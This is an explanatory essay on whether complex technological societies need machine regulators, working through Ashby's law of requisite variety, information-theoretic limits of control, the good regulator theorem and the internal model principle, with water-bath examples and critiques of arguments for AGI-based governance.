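# Do complex technological societies need regulators more complex than humans?

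## What is the claim that society needs regulators more complex than people?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. One of its central results, the law of requisite variety, states that a regulator can hold a system steady only if it has enough different responses to match the different things that can go wrong. A regulator here is anything that acts to keep a system's outcomes within acceptable limits, such as a thermostat, a pilot, a central bank or a computer program, and not only a public agency that makes or enforces rules. Some writers argue from this law that technological societies will need machines to regulate them, because these societies produce more kinds of problems than people have responses for, and produce them faster than people can respond.

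A person can make no mistakes and still fail to keep up with events. Suppose a laboratory attendant must keep twelve water baths between 36° and 37°C by hand. Each adjustment takes a minute, and a bath left alone for more than six minutes drifts out of range, so an attendant who visits the baths in turn can look after six. With twelve, each bath waits twelve minutes between visits and spends about half its time too hot or too cold. Trying harder helps only if it makes each adjustment quicker. A second attendant taking six of the baths would solve the problem, as would insulation that halved the speed of the drift, or a thermostat on each bath. Much of the dispute about machine regulators is over which of these remedies are still available for power grids, markets and epidemics.

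### The basic terms

The vocabulary comes largely from W. Ross Ashby, the English psychiatrist who gave the law its name. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) described regulation in terms of essential variables, disturbances and a regulator. Essential variables are the quantities that must stay within limits. Disturbances are events that would push them out of range if nothing responded, and the regulator weakens this effect. One of his first examples was a water bath whose thermostat keeps the temperature within limits despite disturbances such as a cold draught or a cold object dropped in the water. An automatic pilot likewise keeps yaw, pitch and roll within limits despite gusts of wind, passengers moving about the cabin and unevenness in the engines.

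Ashby was mainly interested in living things, whose essential variables are fairly easy to choose because natural selection has, in effect, settled what matters. A mouse fleeing a cat can take any posture as long as it stays within the set of states that count as a living mouse. Nothing has settled what matters for a society, so somebody has to choose the essential variables before anyone can say whether regulation is working. The food supply and the frequency of the electricity grid are easy candidates, but house prices and the tone of public debate are harder.

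Variety is the measure that connects the links. Ashby defined it as the number of distinguishable elements in a set, or as the logarithm of that number to base 2, measured in bits. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of 52, or 5.7 bits. Bits are convenient because when counts multiply, their values in bits add. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart but cannot sex them, while his wife can sex them but knows nothing of breeds. He distinguishes 3 bits and she distinguishes 1, so together they distinguish 4 bits, or sixteen classes of chick. Similarly, if each of the twelve baths can be too hot, too cold or right, the room has 3<sup>12</sup> = 531,441 possible conditions, about 19 bits.

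The variety of a set depends on who is observing it. A semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions, has 64 distinguishable combinations up close, but only 36 from a distance at which an observer cannot tell one arm from the other. Ashby concluded that variety is not an intrinsic property of a set, and that the observer's powers of discrimination may have to form part of the definition. The variety of the British economy therefore has no definite value until someone specifies which differences count.

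For Ashby, a good regulator stops variety in the disturbances from reaching the essential variables. He imagined exposing two water baths to similar disturbances for a day, then comparing their temperature records. The better bath's record would give no information about what had happened to it. Similarly, someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn cannot tell what the weather is like outside.

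There are two broad ways to get this result, which Ashby illustrated with a tortoise and a fencer. The tortoise's shell makes a wide range of blows and bites nearly harmless. This is variety reduction, which means cutting the number or speed of the disturbances that need a response. Insulating a water bath does this, as do bans, standards, buffer stocks and compulsory delays in a society. The fencer wears no armour, so he watches his opponent and parries each thrust. A regulator in the fencer's position must have the responses ready, and can add to them by variety amplification, which means using more people, better tools, delegation or automation. In either case, what matters is effective variety, the responses that a regulator will actually make in time. The attendant, for example, knows how to correct all twelve baths but reaches only half of them before they drift.

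### The argument in six steps

Set out in these terms, the case for machine regulators runs as follows.

1. To hold a system within limits, a regulator needs enough variety to match the disturbances it faces.
2. Technology raises the variety of the disturbances that societies face.
3. The human capacity to respond has a limit.
4. So regulation by people will, sooner or later, fall short.
5. Machines could supply the missing responses.
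6. So technological societies need machine regulators.

The first premise is a mathematical law that Ashby proved for a simple game of move and counter-move. The claims about technology and human limits are empirical, and someone could accept the law without accepting either.

Ashby came close to the fourth step. He argued that when a system is much larger than its regulator, and the regulator's capacity to take in and pass on information is fixed, the law puts an absolute limit on how much regulation it can achieve, however anyone rearranges it internally. An ecologist trying to hold down an infection across a whole landscape may manage only a fraction of the control he would like. He can choose whether to use it on outbreaks or on spread, on viruses or on bacteria, but he cannot increase it. An economist fighting a slump is in the same position, and so is a psychotherapist, whose patient's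 brain is about as large as his own. Ashby concluded in that passage that the would-be controller should get as near his maximum as he can and give up any "extravagant ideas of what is achievable." But he returned to the problem in the book's last chapter, which is about amplifying regulation and, with it, intelligence.

Ashby's limit holds only if the regulator's capacity is fixed. The ecologist's own capacity may be, but the capacity of a public health service that can hire more ecologists is not fixed in the same way. Ashby also held that size in itself is usually irrelevant. A very large system is hard to regulate when its many parts bring in many independent disturbances, which they often do, but a country with twice the population does not automatically need a regulator with twice the capacity. The second premise therefore needs evidence about disturbances, and figures showing that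 societies have become bigger, richer or more connected are at best a proxy for that evidence.

The argument also jumps from the fifth step, that machines *could* make up the shortfall, to the sixth, that societies *need* them to. In the laboratory that would not follow, because a second attendant or some insulation would have worked as well. A defender of the argument has to show that organising people better and reducing the disturbances would both fall short, and most of the disagreement is about whether they would.

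### More complex than whom?

"More complex than humans" can mean at least three things: more complex than one person, more complex than any human organisation, or more complex than all people working together without machines. Writers often switch between these meanings within a page.

The United States tariff schedule shows how much the first two differ. Atreides (2023), in *The Human Governance Problem*, calls the 2022 edition, at 4,334 pages, a monument to the complexity of modern government, and doubts that even the most talented individuals could handle such complexity without simplifying it heavily. If the claim is about one person, it is true and hardly worth arguing over. No official knows the whole schedule, and no customs service has ever depended on one who did. A customs service divides the work, so the officer who knows textiles need not know machine tools. Whether the service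 as a whole regulates imports well enough is a separate and contested question. Atreides thinks that much is lost when specialists communicate and that gaps keep opening between their fields, which may be true, but the length of the schedule is not evidence for it.

Atreides also quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that the data for a whole society's economic calculations are never "given to a single mind." Hayek wanted to leave decisions with the many people who each hold a piece of the knowledge and let prices coordinate them, not to build a larger mind. He and Atreides agree about the limits of a single person but disagree about what people can do together.

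The third reading can be true of very simple machines. When a short circuit occurs, a circuit breaker cuts the current in a fraction of a second. No crowd of watchers could do that by hand, because a crowd reacts no faster than its quickest member. A device with two positions therefore does a job that all of humanity could not do unaided. It is faster than people but has far less variety than any of them. If "more complex than humans" means only this, societies have had such regulators for a long time and the claim adds nothing new. The claim worth debating is that some regulation requires judgement, with more distinctions and more responses than any organisation of people with ordinary tools can manage.

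### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

Atreides defends that version outright. His key term is cognitive bandwidth, roughly the amount of information a mind can handle. When a problem exceeds it, he argues, people fall back on cognitive biases, the mental short cuts that produce systematic errors, or on automated systems they do not understand. Safeguards against bias make government more complicated, which pushes people back towards the short cuts. He thinks even a moderately sized city is already too complex for teams of people to manage with established methods. His remedy is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could expand its own capacity to fit the problem and analyse it far beyond what "any human or group of humans" could manage.

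His evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in which people absorbed in a task failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. That finding concerns the attention of individuals, and organisations exist partly because individuals miss things. He also cites the Colorado River. Since 1922 the states of the American south-west have allocated 15 million acre-feet of its water a year, although its average flow is significantly less. This is a serious failure of government, but one person can compare two numbers, and it is hard to see how more bandwidth would have prevented it. Elsewhere in the same paper he writes that groups of people become, in effect, superintelligent when they work through structures that reduce bias, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no group is capable of the job.

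He does try to rule out the other remedies, arguing that a system can be simplified only while someone can still comprehend the whole of it. Ashby's scheme gives no obvious support for this. The tortoise doesn't need to comprehend the dog for its shell to work, and a legislature can ban a product without a full model of its market. His definition of AGI is also more demanding than the argument requires. He reserves the term for systems with consciousness, emotional experience and free will, but the law of requisite variety doesn't require a regulator to have feelings. He regards today's narrower AI, above all the recommendation systems of social media, as a large part of the problem.

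Atreides has a stake in the outcome. He writes that his lab is preparing AGI systems of the kind he recommends, describes choosing the material for its first demonstration system, and argues that the major technology companies are the least likely to build AGI as he defines it. He could still be right, but his stake is a reason to want independent support for his more sweeping statements, such as the one about cities, for which he gives no measurement.

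Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), two legal scholars and a mathematician, take a more guarded position in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, which deals with the governance of AI in particular. They consider a flaw in a widely used automated stock-trading tool. Any remedy would have to work across a very large number of firms and settings before losses spread. They argue that manual oversight may be ineffective at that scale, and that automated forms of oversight may become necessary "despite their shortcomings and potential risks." They also warn that using AI models to evaluate other AI models could create feedback loops that nobody can forecast in detail. Their argument is about scale and speed in one domain, and does not depend on machines understanding society better than people do.

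Others doubt that the law can support such claims at all. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby’s law of requisite variety*, a self-published chapter, calls its application to institutions and whole nations "more art than science." The semaphore example partly supports this complaint, since variety can't be measured until the observer and the relevant distinctions are specified. But the complaint applies to loose uses of the law, and a carefully specified case, such as one grid with one list of faults, could still answer it. Other critics accept the law but dispute what follows from it. The complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam has argued that networks of people can handle what no individual can, and Andrew Haldane argued, while at the Bank of England, that complicated finance calls for simple rules.

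### Needing machines and letting them decide

Someone can accept all six steps and still deny that machines should decide. The steps show only that machines are needed for some sensing, calculating or correcting that people cannot do well enough or fast enough. Deciding would also include choosing which variables are essential, where their limits lie, and what gives way when two of them conflict. A thermostat, for example, runs all day without human input, but a person chose the range of 36° to 37°C. The law of requisite variety does not address whether machines should make such choices, because it takes the goal as given and covers only what reaching it requires.

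Atreides officially makes only the first claim. The AGI he describes would supply advice and analysis "without directly making any governing decisions." But he also thinks it absolutely critical that governments seek and adopt that advice, which makes it harder to keep the AGI's role purely advisory. If no group of people can analyse the problem to the same depth, officials cannot check the advice by redoing the analysis. They could judge it by its results, test parts of it, or simply trust it. If they simply trust it, the AGI is making the decisions, whatever its formal role.

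## What does the law of requisite variety prove?

The law of requisite variety, on which the case for machine regulators rests, is a theorem about a two-player game. Ashby sets regulation aside, proves the theorem for the game, and then applies it to regulation. This order is useful because the proof depends on a condition that short statements of the law often omit.

### The game

Two players, D and R, use a table of letters. D chooses a row, and R sees the choice and then chooses a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R wins if that letter is the one R wanted. D stands for the disturbances, R for the regulator, and the table for everything the regulator has to take as given, such as how fast a water bath loses heat.

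In Ashby's opening example each player has three moves, and every row contains the letters a, b and c once. R can therefore always get any chosen letter whatever D does, even if a third party chooses the letter and changes it from round to round. Ashby used this to distinguish the controller, who chooses the target, from the regulator, who achieves it. The controller needs only enough variety to specify the target, however many disturbances the regulator has to deal with.

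Other tables make the game hopeless or trivial. R cannot get an a from a row that has none. If every entry in a column is a, R can play that column every time without looking. Ashby ruled out the trivial tables by requiring that no outcome appear twice in the same column, so that if the response stays the same, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. R can then hold the outcome steady only by watching D and changing its response.

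### Nine disturbances and three responses

Suppose that draughts and cold flasks can leave a water bath anywhere from four degrees too cold to four degrees too hot, in whole degrees, which makes nine disturbances. The regulator has three responses: cool the bath by three degrees, do nothing, or warm it by three degrees. The table shows where the bath ends up, with the best response to each disturbance in bold.

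| Deviation at first | Cool by 3° | Do nothing | Warm by 3° |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4° | −7° | −4° | **−1°** |
| −3° | −6° | −3° | **0°** |
| −2° | −5° | −2° | **+1°** |
| −1° | −4° | **−1°** | +2° |
| 0° | −3° | **0°** | +3° |
| +1° | −2° | **+1°** | +4° |
| +2° | **−1°** | +2° | +5° |
| +3° | **0°** | +3° | +6° |
| +4° | **+1°** | +4° | +7° |

No temperature appears twice in a column, so the condition holds. The best play cuts nine possible temperatures to three, and no other play could cut them further. Each temperature appears at most once in each of the three columns, so it can be the result for at most three of the nine disturbances, and covering all nine takes at least three temperatures.

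In general, with r disturbances and c responses, at least r/c outcomes remain. Measured in bits, the division becomes a subtraction. Nine disturbances have a variety of 3.17 bits and three responses have 1.58, which leaves 1.58 bits, or three outcomes. With V for variety in bits, the law reads:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Ashby's short version is that "variety can destroy variety."

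If the bath may be a degree out either way, all three outcomes are acceptable, and the regulator handles all nine disturbances with only three responses. If the bath has to be exactly right, the regulator succeeds for only three of the nine disturbances and would need nine responses to succeed for all of them. People often say the law requires a regulator to have at least as much variety as the system it regulates. *Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online cybernetics reference work Principia Cybernetica Web, states it this way. For tables that meet the condition, that rule is right only when a single outcome is acceptable, and a regulator can succeed with much less variety when more outcomes are.

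Widening the limits is therefore another remedy, alongside adding responses and removing disturbances. Other things equal, a central bank that must keep inflation between 1 and 3 per cent needs less variety than one that must hit 2 per cent exactly, but the public has to live with a wider range of inflation.

The law limits how far a regulator can reduce the number of outcomes, but it does not guarantee that the remaining outcomes are good. Suppose the heater and cooler can shift the bath by only one degree instead of three. The regulator still has three responses and could still cut the outcomes to three by steering every disturbance to −3°, 0° or +3°, but −3° and +3° are too far from the target to be useful. If it tries instead to keep the bath within a degree of the target, it succeeds for only five of the nine disturbances because its equipment is too weak, even though it has enough variety.

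The regulator, R, may also be unable to reach the minimum. Ashby's own example has nine rows and three columns as well, but every entry in one row is b, so R cannot avoid b there. Other rows have no outcomes in common, and even the best play leaves five outcomes rather than the minimum of three. Ashby's proof gives the least variety that could remain with the most favourable table. Requisite variety is therefore necessary for regulation but not sufficient.

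### Information and buffering

A count of disturbances gives common and rare ones equal weight. Entropy, which *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 2001) defines as a probabilistic measure of variety, also depends on how likely each one is. It measures, in bits, an observer's average uncertainty about which possibility will occur. When the nine deviations are equally likely, their entropy is 3.17 bits, the same as their variety. If the bath is at the right temperature 99 per cent of the time and the other eight deviations share the remainder equally, the entropy is only about 0.11 bits.

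Ashby proved the law in this form as well. Let H(D) be the entropy of the disturbances and H(E) that of the outcomes. Let I(R;D) be the mutual information between response and disturbance, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Then:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(R;D)

The proof takes three steps.

1. Knowing the response cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain. So H(E) is at least H(E|R), the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the response is known.
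2. By the condition on the table, different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is fixed. So H(E|R) is at least H(D|R), the uncertainty about the disturbance that remains once the response is known.
3. By definition, H(D|R) equals H(D) − I(R;D).

This form shows that responses help only if they are matched to the disturbances. A regulator that picks one of its three responses at random has 1.58 bits of variety but no mutual information with the disturbances. It does worse than a regulator that does nothing, because the bath can end up at any of fifteen temperatures, with an entropy of 3.78 bits instead of 3.17. Poor instruments have a milder effect. Suppose the thermometer shows only whether the bath is at least two degrees too cold. The regulator can then usefully employ only two of its three responses. Each reading carries 0.92 bits, so at least 2.25 bits of uncertainty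 must remain, and the best strategy leaves 2.50.

Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His intelligence comes through ten signallers, each sending sixty letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. They bring him 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the ten million he would need for complete regulation. Even with perfect intelligence he could not keep up, because he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. Military genius cannot overcome this limit if all those manoeuvres need different replies, but a general behind good walls could ignore most of them.

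The walls, like the tortoise's shell, are a case of buffering. Ashby allowed for it by relaxing his condition so that each outcome may appear k times in a column. That lowers the minimum by log k bits. Later writers call this amount K, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by the cyberneticians Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, gives the law as:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

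Suppose that insulation lets only a third of each deviation through to the bath, and that only whole degrees matter. The nine deviations become −1°, 0° and +1° before the regulator acts. Each outcome now occurs three times in the "do nothing" column, so K is 1.58 bits. Three responses, one degree apart, can hold the bath exactly at the target, because 3.17 − 1.58 − 1.58 is zero after allowing for rounding.

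Heylighen and Joslyn reject the rule that a regulator must match its disturbances in variety, because the rule ignores K, the buffering term. Their example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet finds food and avoids poison among many kinds of danger. Its success depends as much on a wide range of acceptable outcomes as on buffering, since any spot with food and no poison will do.

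They also advise designers to give a system as much internal variety as possible, because the disturbances it might meet are unlimited. The inequality does not support this advice, because it sets a minimum and gives no reason to go far above it. Extra variety also has a drawback, which Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* with a delivery company. If the company gave its drivers unlimited discretion, it might gain flexibility, but the drivers would have more room to work against its goals.

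With both corrections, the first premise of the argument for machine regulators becomes:

V(responses) ≥ V(disturbances) − K − V(acceptable outcomes)

Showing that a regulator has too little variety requires all four quantities, but most arguments about society include at best a rough idea of the disturbances.

### Shannon's theorem and the value of feedback

Ashby found his law while working on regulation in biology. As he recounts in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted 1991), he realised only afterwards that it was related to a theorem about noisy messages by the mathematician Claude Shannon. It is the tenth theorem in the work that founded information theory.

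Suppose a telegraph line randomly flips 11 per cent of the bits sent over it. An observer who can see the input and the output sends corrections to the receiver over a second line. Random flips at that rate have an entropy of about half a bit for every bit sent. With a suitable code, the receiver can repair all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if the second line can carry at least that much, but not if it can carry less. Ashby matched each part of this setup to a part of a regulated system, with the noise as the disturbance and the correction line as the regulator. The message in his case is constant, because the regulator's job is to "transmit" an outcome that never changes.

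Principia Cybernetica Web's *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory* calls the theorem an isomorph of the law, meaning that the two have the same structure. The limits they set do match, but Shannon also proved that enough capacity makes correction possible. He could prove this because a receiver can always undo a flipped bit once the error is identified. A regulator, however, may know exactly what has gone wrong and have no response that puts it right, as in the row of b's. For example, a public health agency can have perfect data on an epidemic but no treatment or vaccine to stop it.

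Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a related limit for control systems in general. They compared two ways of controlling a system whose state is uncertain. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the state, like someone pulling a hand brake. A closed-loop controller measures the state first and chooses its action to suit. If ΔH is the amount of entropy that the controller removes, X the state of the system and C the state of the controller, then:

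ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

Here ΔH(open) is the most entropy the controller could remove without observing the system. Each bit of information it gathers lets it remove at most one more bit.

Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. If the two states are equally likely, acting without observing the state achieves nothing. A controller that observes it first gains one bit of information, which is just enough to put the system in state 0 every time. But if the controller had a reset that sent both states to 0, it would not need to observe the state. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer follow-up, they class such actions as many-to-one. A reset lets a regulator act without knowing the state, but it also erases any differences that someone wanted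 to keep. For example, closing every school in a country during an epidemic requires less information than closing only those with cases.

Touchette and Lloyd also applied the limit to chaotic systems, in which small errors grow. If errors double at every step whatever the controller does, it must gather at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. If its measurements are too coarse to provide that, the uncertainty will still grow, even if the controller uses every reading perfectly. This makes precise the worry that events can change too fast for people to manage, but only for systems whose rate of error growth can be measured.

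The result has limits. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) restates it as a bound on a single action, and cites separate results for repeated actions in physical systems. Lower entropy also does not always mean a better outcome. For example, if a bath is always exactly ten degrees too cold, the error in its temperature has zero entropy. Touchette and Lloyd say that control requires the ability to limit entropy, but that this ability is not enough. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the analysis to convex cost functions, which can account for how far each outcome is from the target.

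### From the game to real regulators

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology". He argues that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of contrary cases and may miss options when they design controllers. Ashby would have accepted part of this. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot, so no invention will overturn it and no failure of government can confirm it. Evidence can show only whether a given situation meets the law's condition and what the quantities are. Dewhurst's warning applies to people who apply the law without checking these. For instance, if buffering already absorbs most of the disturbances, a designer who looks for more responses is wasting effort.

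In measuring the variety of disturbances, two disturbances count separately only if they need different responses. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler knows that one of three guests is coming to dinner, but not which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler needs only the gin and sherry to satisfy any of them, because sherry suits both men. Likewise, a building can catch fire in hundreds of ways, but most of them require the same response from the people inside, which is to leave. Listing the new kinds of event that a technology has made possible is therefore not enough to show that regulators need new responses.

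A large number of possible conditions also doesn't mean that any single regulator has to be complex. The twelve water baths have 531,441 possible conditions, but twelve thermostats with three responses each have just as many joint responses. Each thermostat has to handle only its own three cases. When disturbances are independent and each has its own remedy, the variety of responses multiplies as fast as the variety of disturbances. Regulation becomes difficult when many parts have to respond together, which a later, multi-scale version of the law addresses.

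Ashby applied the law to dictators. He wrote that it limited Hitler's power of regulation to one man-power, although people commonly said his control over Germany was total. He added that the future would have to test whether this was true. The claim can be true only of the choices Hitler made himself. The officials who worked out the details made their own choices, so the regime as a whole had far more variety than its leader, though he could not have checked most of what it did.

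The law applies to moving targets as well as fixed ones. Ashby points out that a searchlight following an aircraft swings through a wide range of angles, but the angle between its beam and the aircraft stays at zero. Similarly, a government that wants incomes to grow by 2 per cent a year is trying to hold a rate steady. The law therefore still applies when people want a society to change, although it may be harder to agree on what to hold constant.

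### Intrinsic and effective variety

A regulator's responses are also easy to miscount, because many are available in principle but not used in practice. Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is everything it is able to do, from its effective variety, which is what it will actually do. Their example is a heating system. The system lacks intrinsic variety if it cannot warm the room during a blizzard. It also lacks intrinsic variety if its thermostat takes a reading only once a year, because it then lacks temporal variety, the ability to sense and act often enough. A system with plenty of power and a good thermostat will still fail in the blizzard if someone has set it never to run at full power, because that setting makes its effective variety lower than its intrinsic variety.

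Chin and colleagues hold that Ashby's law refers to effective variety. Ashby does not draw this distinction, and at one point he refers to the moves that R "uses, or has available", but his proof supports their reading because only the moves that R makes affect the outcomes. If the regulator of the nine-deviation bath could cool it but never does, six outcomes remain, although three were possible. Intrinsic variety still matters because it limits effective variety. If intrinsic variety is too low, the regulator needs new powers or tools, because better decisions will not be enough. If only effective variety is too low, the problem may be much easier to fix. For example, an agency that could recall dangerous products but only ever sends warning letters does not need to be replaced by a more complex regulator.

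Chin and colleagues extend the idea to whole societies. A democracy needs enough capacity to correct its own mistakes, and it has less of that capacity when elections are too far apart or nobody can remove leaders between them. They add that a social system with enough variety today may not have enough tomorrow, because norms, beliefs and knowledge change in ways its designers may not see. Both players in Ashby's game can see the whole table, but a government has to work out the rows as it goes along, so it can only estimate how much variety it needs.

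### Variety is not intelligence

The law relates the variety of responses to the variety of disturbances, not the intelligence of the regulator to the complexity of the system. Suppose a warehouse holds a million different parts, each on its own shelf, and an order may come in for any of them. A response must pick out one shelf in a million, which takes about 20 bits. Few clerks could memorise the list, but a clerk with a printed index can fill every order, and the index has no intelligence. So a regulator can need more variety than a person can hold in mind without needing to think better than a person.

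Intelligence matters for finding out which response goes with which disturbance. The bath's regulator has three possible responses to each of nine disturbances, so there are 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 possible strategies, and exactly one of them always keeps the bath within a degree of the target. The proof of the law assumes a player who can look up the right response in the table. Ashby thought that machines might amplify this kind of selection too, but that is a separate argument from the law. Trial and error would be enough for a water bath, because a regulator could try every response to every disturbance in 27 attempts and its mistakes would do little harm. A regulator can't learn to handle a banking collapse or a pandemic by trying each response in turn, so it has to find the right ones some other way, for instance from a model of how the system behaves.

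## Must a good regulator contain a model of what it regulates?

By 1970 researchers were modelling the air traffic around New York, the hormones of pregnant sheep and the flows of money between banking centres because a model might help. Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) that their theorem made modelling compulsory, both for designers of airports and for the brain. If so, a regulator of society needs a model of society as well as enough responses, and no person could hold such a model in mind. But the theorem is much narrower than the paper's title suggests, and later authors had to look for other conditions under which a regulator does need a model.

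### The theorem and its proof

In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. The system, S, includes the bird's flight, the gun's position and everything else outside the hunter's brain that affects the shot. The regulator, R, is what happens inside the brain. Together they determine the outcome, Z, which is a hit or a miss. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), is as low as possible. A hunter who always misses also meets this standard, because the outcome never varies, but their proof depends on defining success this way.

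The states of the system occur with fixed probabilities, and the regulator may respond to each state in one way or vary its response at random. The theorem is that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy always responds to a given state in the same way, so its response is a function of the state, which Conant and Ashby write as h: S → R.

To prove this, suppose that a regulator that keeps the entropy of outcomes as low as possible sometimes responds to the same state in different ways, and that these responses lead to different outcomes. If it instead always chose the response that leads to the outcome that is more probable overall, the probabilities of the outcomes would become more unequal and their entropy would fall. This contradicts the assumption that the entropy was already as low as possible. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to a state only if every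 variant leads to the same outcome. It can then use just one of these variants without changing the outcomes, which makes its response a function of the state.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. The regulator can produce the same outcome in all three, but in one of them it tosses a coin to choose between a response that produces that outcome and one that doesn't. The usual outcome then occurs five times in six, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits, compared with zero if the regulator didn't toss the coin and always produced the usual outcome.

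The last step of the proof depends on the word "simplest". A regulator that tosses a coin between two equally effective responses does as well as one that doesn't, but Conant and Ashby accept that it is not a model in their sense and call it unnecessarily complex. So the "every" in their title is wrong, even by their own definition.

### How little a model can be

Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only the function h. Suppose a flood barrier should close when the river reaches three metres, and a gauge shows the level in whole centimetres from 0 to 499. The river has 500 possible states, and the barrier has two responses, open for 300 of those states and closed for the other 200. The rule "close at 300" is a perfect regulator and therefore a model of the river, although anyone who sees the barrier closed can tell only that the water is at least three metres deep.

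Conant and Ashby describe the regulator as isomorphic with the system, which would mean that each state of the system had its own counterpart in the regulator. Their proof gives only a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves some of a system's structure but may merge many of its states into one. The barrier's rule, for example, reduces almost 9 bits of variety in the river to at most one bit. A model in this sense can be far simpler than what it models, so the theorem doesn't imply that a regulator must be as complex as the system it regulates.

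The model can even be empty. If one response suits every state, as in the game where R can always play the same column, h assigns that response to every state. The regulator then passes the test without registering anything about the system.

### Criticisms

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that Conant and Ashby assume the regulator has perfect information, because they let it respond directly to the state of the system. He also finds their notion of a model "rather silly", because a device that merely copied its input to its output would qualify. The printed index in the warehouse would also qualify as a model of the incoming orders.

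The first fault is easier to repair. If the regulator receives an observation, X, instead of the state itself, the original proof still holds as long as X is enough to work out the state. Otherwise, the best response depends on how probable each state is given X (the posterior distribution). For example, two sets of symptoms call for the same treatment if each disease is as likely given one set as given the other. Wentworth proves this for a regulator that maximises expected utility, the average value of its results weighted by their probability, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves it for one that minimises entropy. Both proofs show only that the regulator behaves as if it had worked out the probabilities. Internally, it may be just a long list of instructions.

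A reader commenting on the second of these essays made the more practical objection that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything. Conant and Ashby had a partial answer. A thermostat is error-controlled, meaning that it acts only after the temperature has moved. They thought much of their argument still applied to such devices, but considered them inferior to regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance. A cow has both kinds of regulator. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But in a stream of ice-cold air, its blood grows warmer at first, because its skin senses the cold and its body reacts before the blood has cooled.

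The cow example suggests why knowledge of causes is useful. An error-controlled regulator can manage with very little of it if small errors are tolerable and appear in time to correct them. A heating system can wait for the room to cool, but a bank supervisor who waits for the first big failure may be too late, and so needs some idea of what leads to failures.

### When a regulator does need a model

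Wentworth's main repair gives the regulator a limited memory. Suppose a public health institute surveys the population in winter but learns only in summer whether it faces measles, a heatwave or contaminated water. It can't keep all its records, so it has to decide in advance what to throw away. If only measles were possible, it could keep the vaccination records and little else, but it has to keep more as the possible emergencies become more varied.

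The theorem has four conditions. The regulator makes the best possible decisions. Information arrives in at least two rounds, so the regulator has to remember some of it. The regulator stores no more than it needs. And the later information can pose many different problems, so that for any two posterior distributions the first round might produce, at least one problem has a different best response under each. The memory must keep these two distributions apart, because merging them would sometimes lead to the wrong decision. It must also merge observations that lead to the same distribution, because keeping them apart would take more memory than necessary. So the memory holds exactly the posterior distribution, in some encoding. This is a model in the ordinary sense, an internal record of what the world is probably like. The regulator needs this model because of the range of problems it may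 face.

Control engineers had reached a related result by a different route. Francis and Wonham published their internal model principle in the 1970s, and Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, restates it for systems in general. One of his examples is the integrator, a standard component of industrial controllers, and a water bath that loses heat at a constant rate d shows how it works. If the heater's power u is proportional to the shortfall in temperature e, so that u = ke, the bath settles where ke = d. It stays too cold by d/k. A larger k reduces the shortfall but never removes it. An integrator adds up the errors instead:

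u(t + 1) = u(t) + k·e(t)

If k is small enough for the bath to settle, it settles only when e is zero and the power equals the loss. The rule is then u(t + 1) = u(t). A constant heat loss follows the same rule, and in that sense the controller contains a model of the disturbance. For a heat loss that rose and fell each day, the controller would need a component that could produce a daily cycle.

Wonham's proof assumes that regulation is perfect, that the whole system settles down from any starting point, that the controller responds to the outside world only when there is an error, and that it can in effect detect the state of that world. Under these assumptions, the controller must contain a faithful copy of the process that produces the disturbances. Wonham adds that the principle captures only a primitive kind of intelligence and does not cover learning.

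Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, consider some of these assumptions too strong. When there is noise and a margin for error, as with a water bath that must stay between 36° and 37°C in a draughty room, the controller has to keep reacting even while the temperature is within range. They also define a model more strictly than Conant and Ashby did. For systems that run without outside input, a model may merge states of what it models but has to change in step with it. A twelve-hour clock merges 3 a.m. with 3 p.m., but it advances an hour whenever the day does. The flood barrier fails this test because whether a closed gate should still be closed in an hour depends on the river's height, which the gate's position doesn't record.

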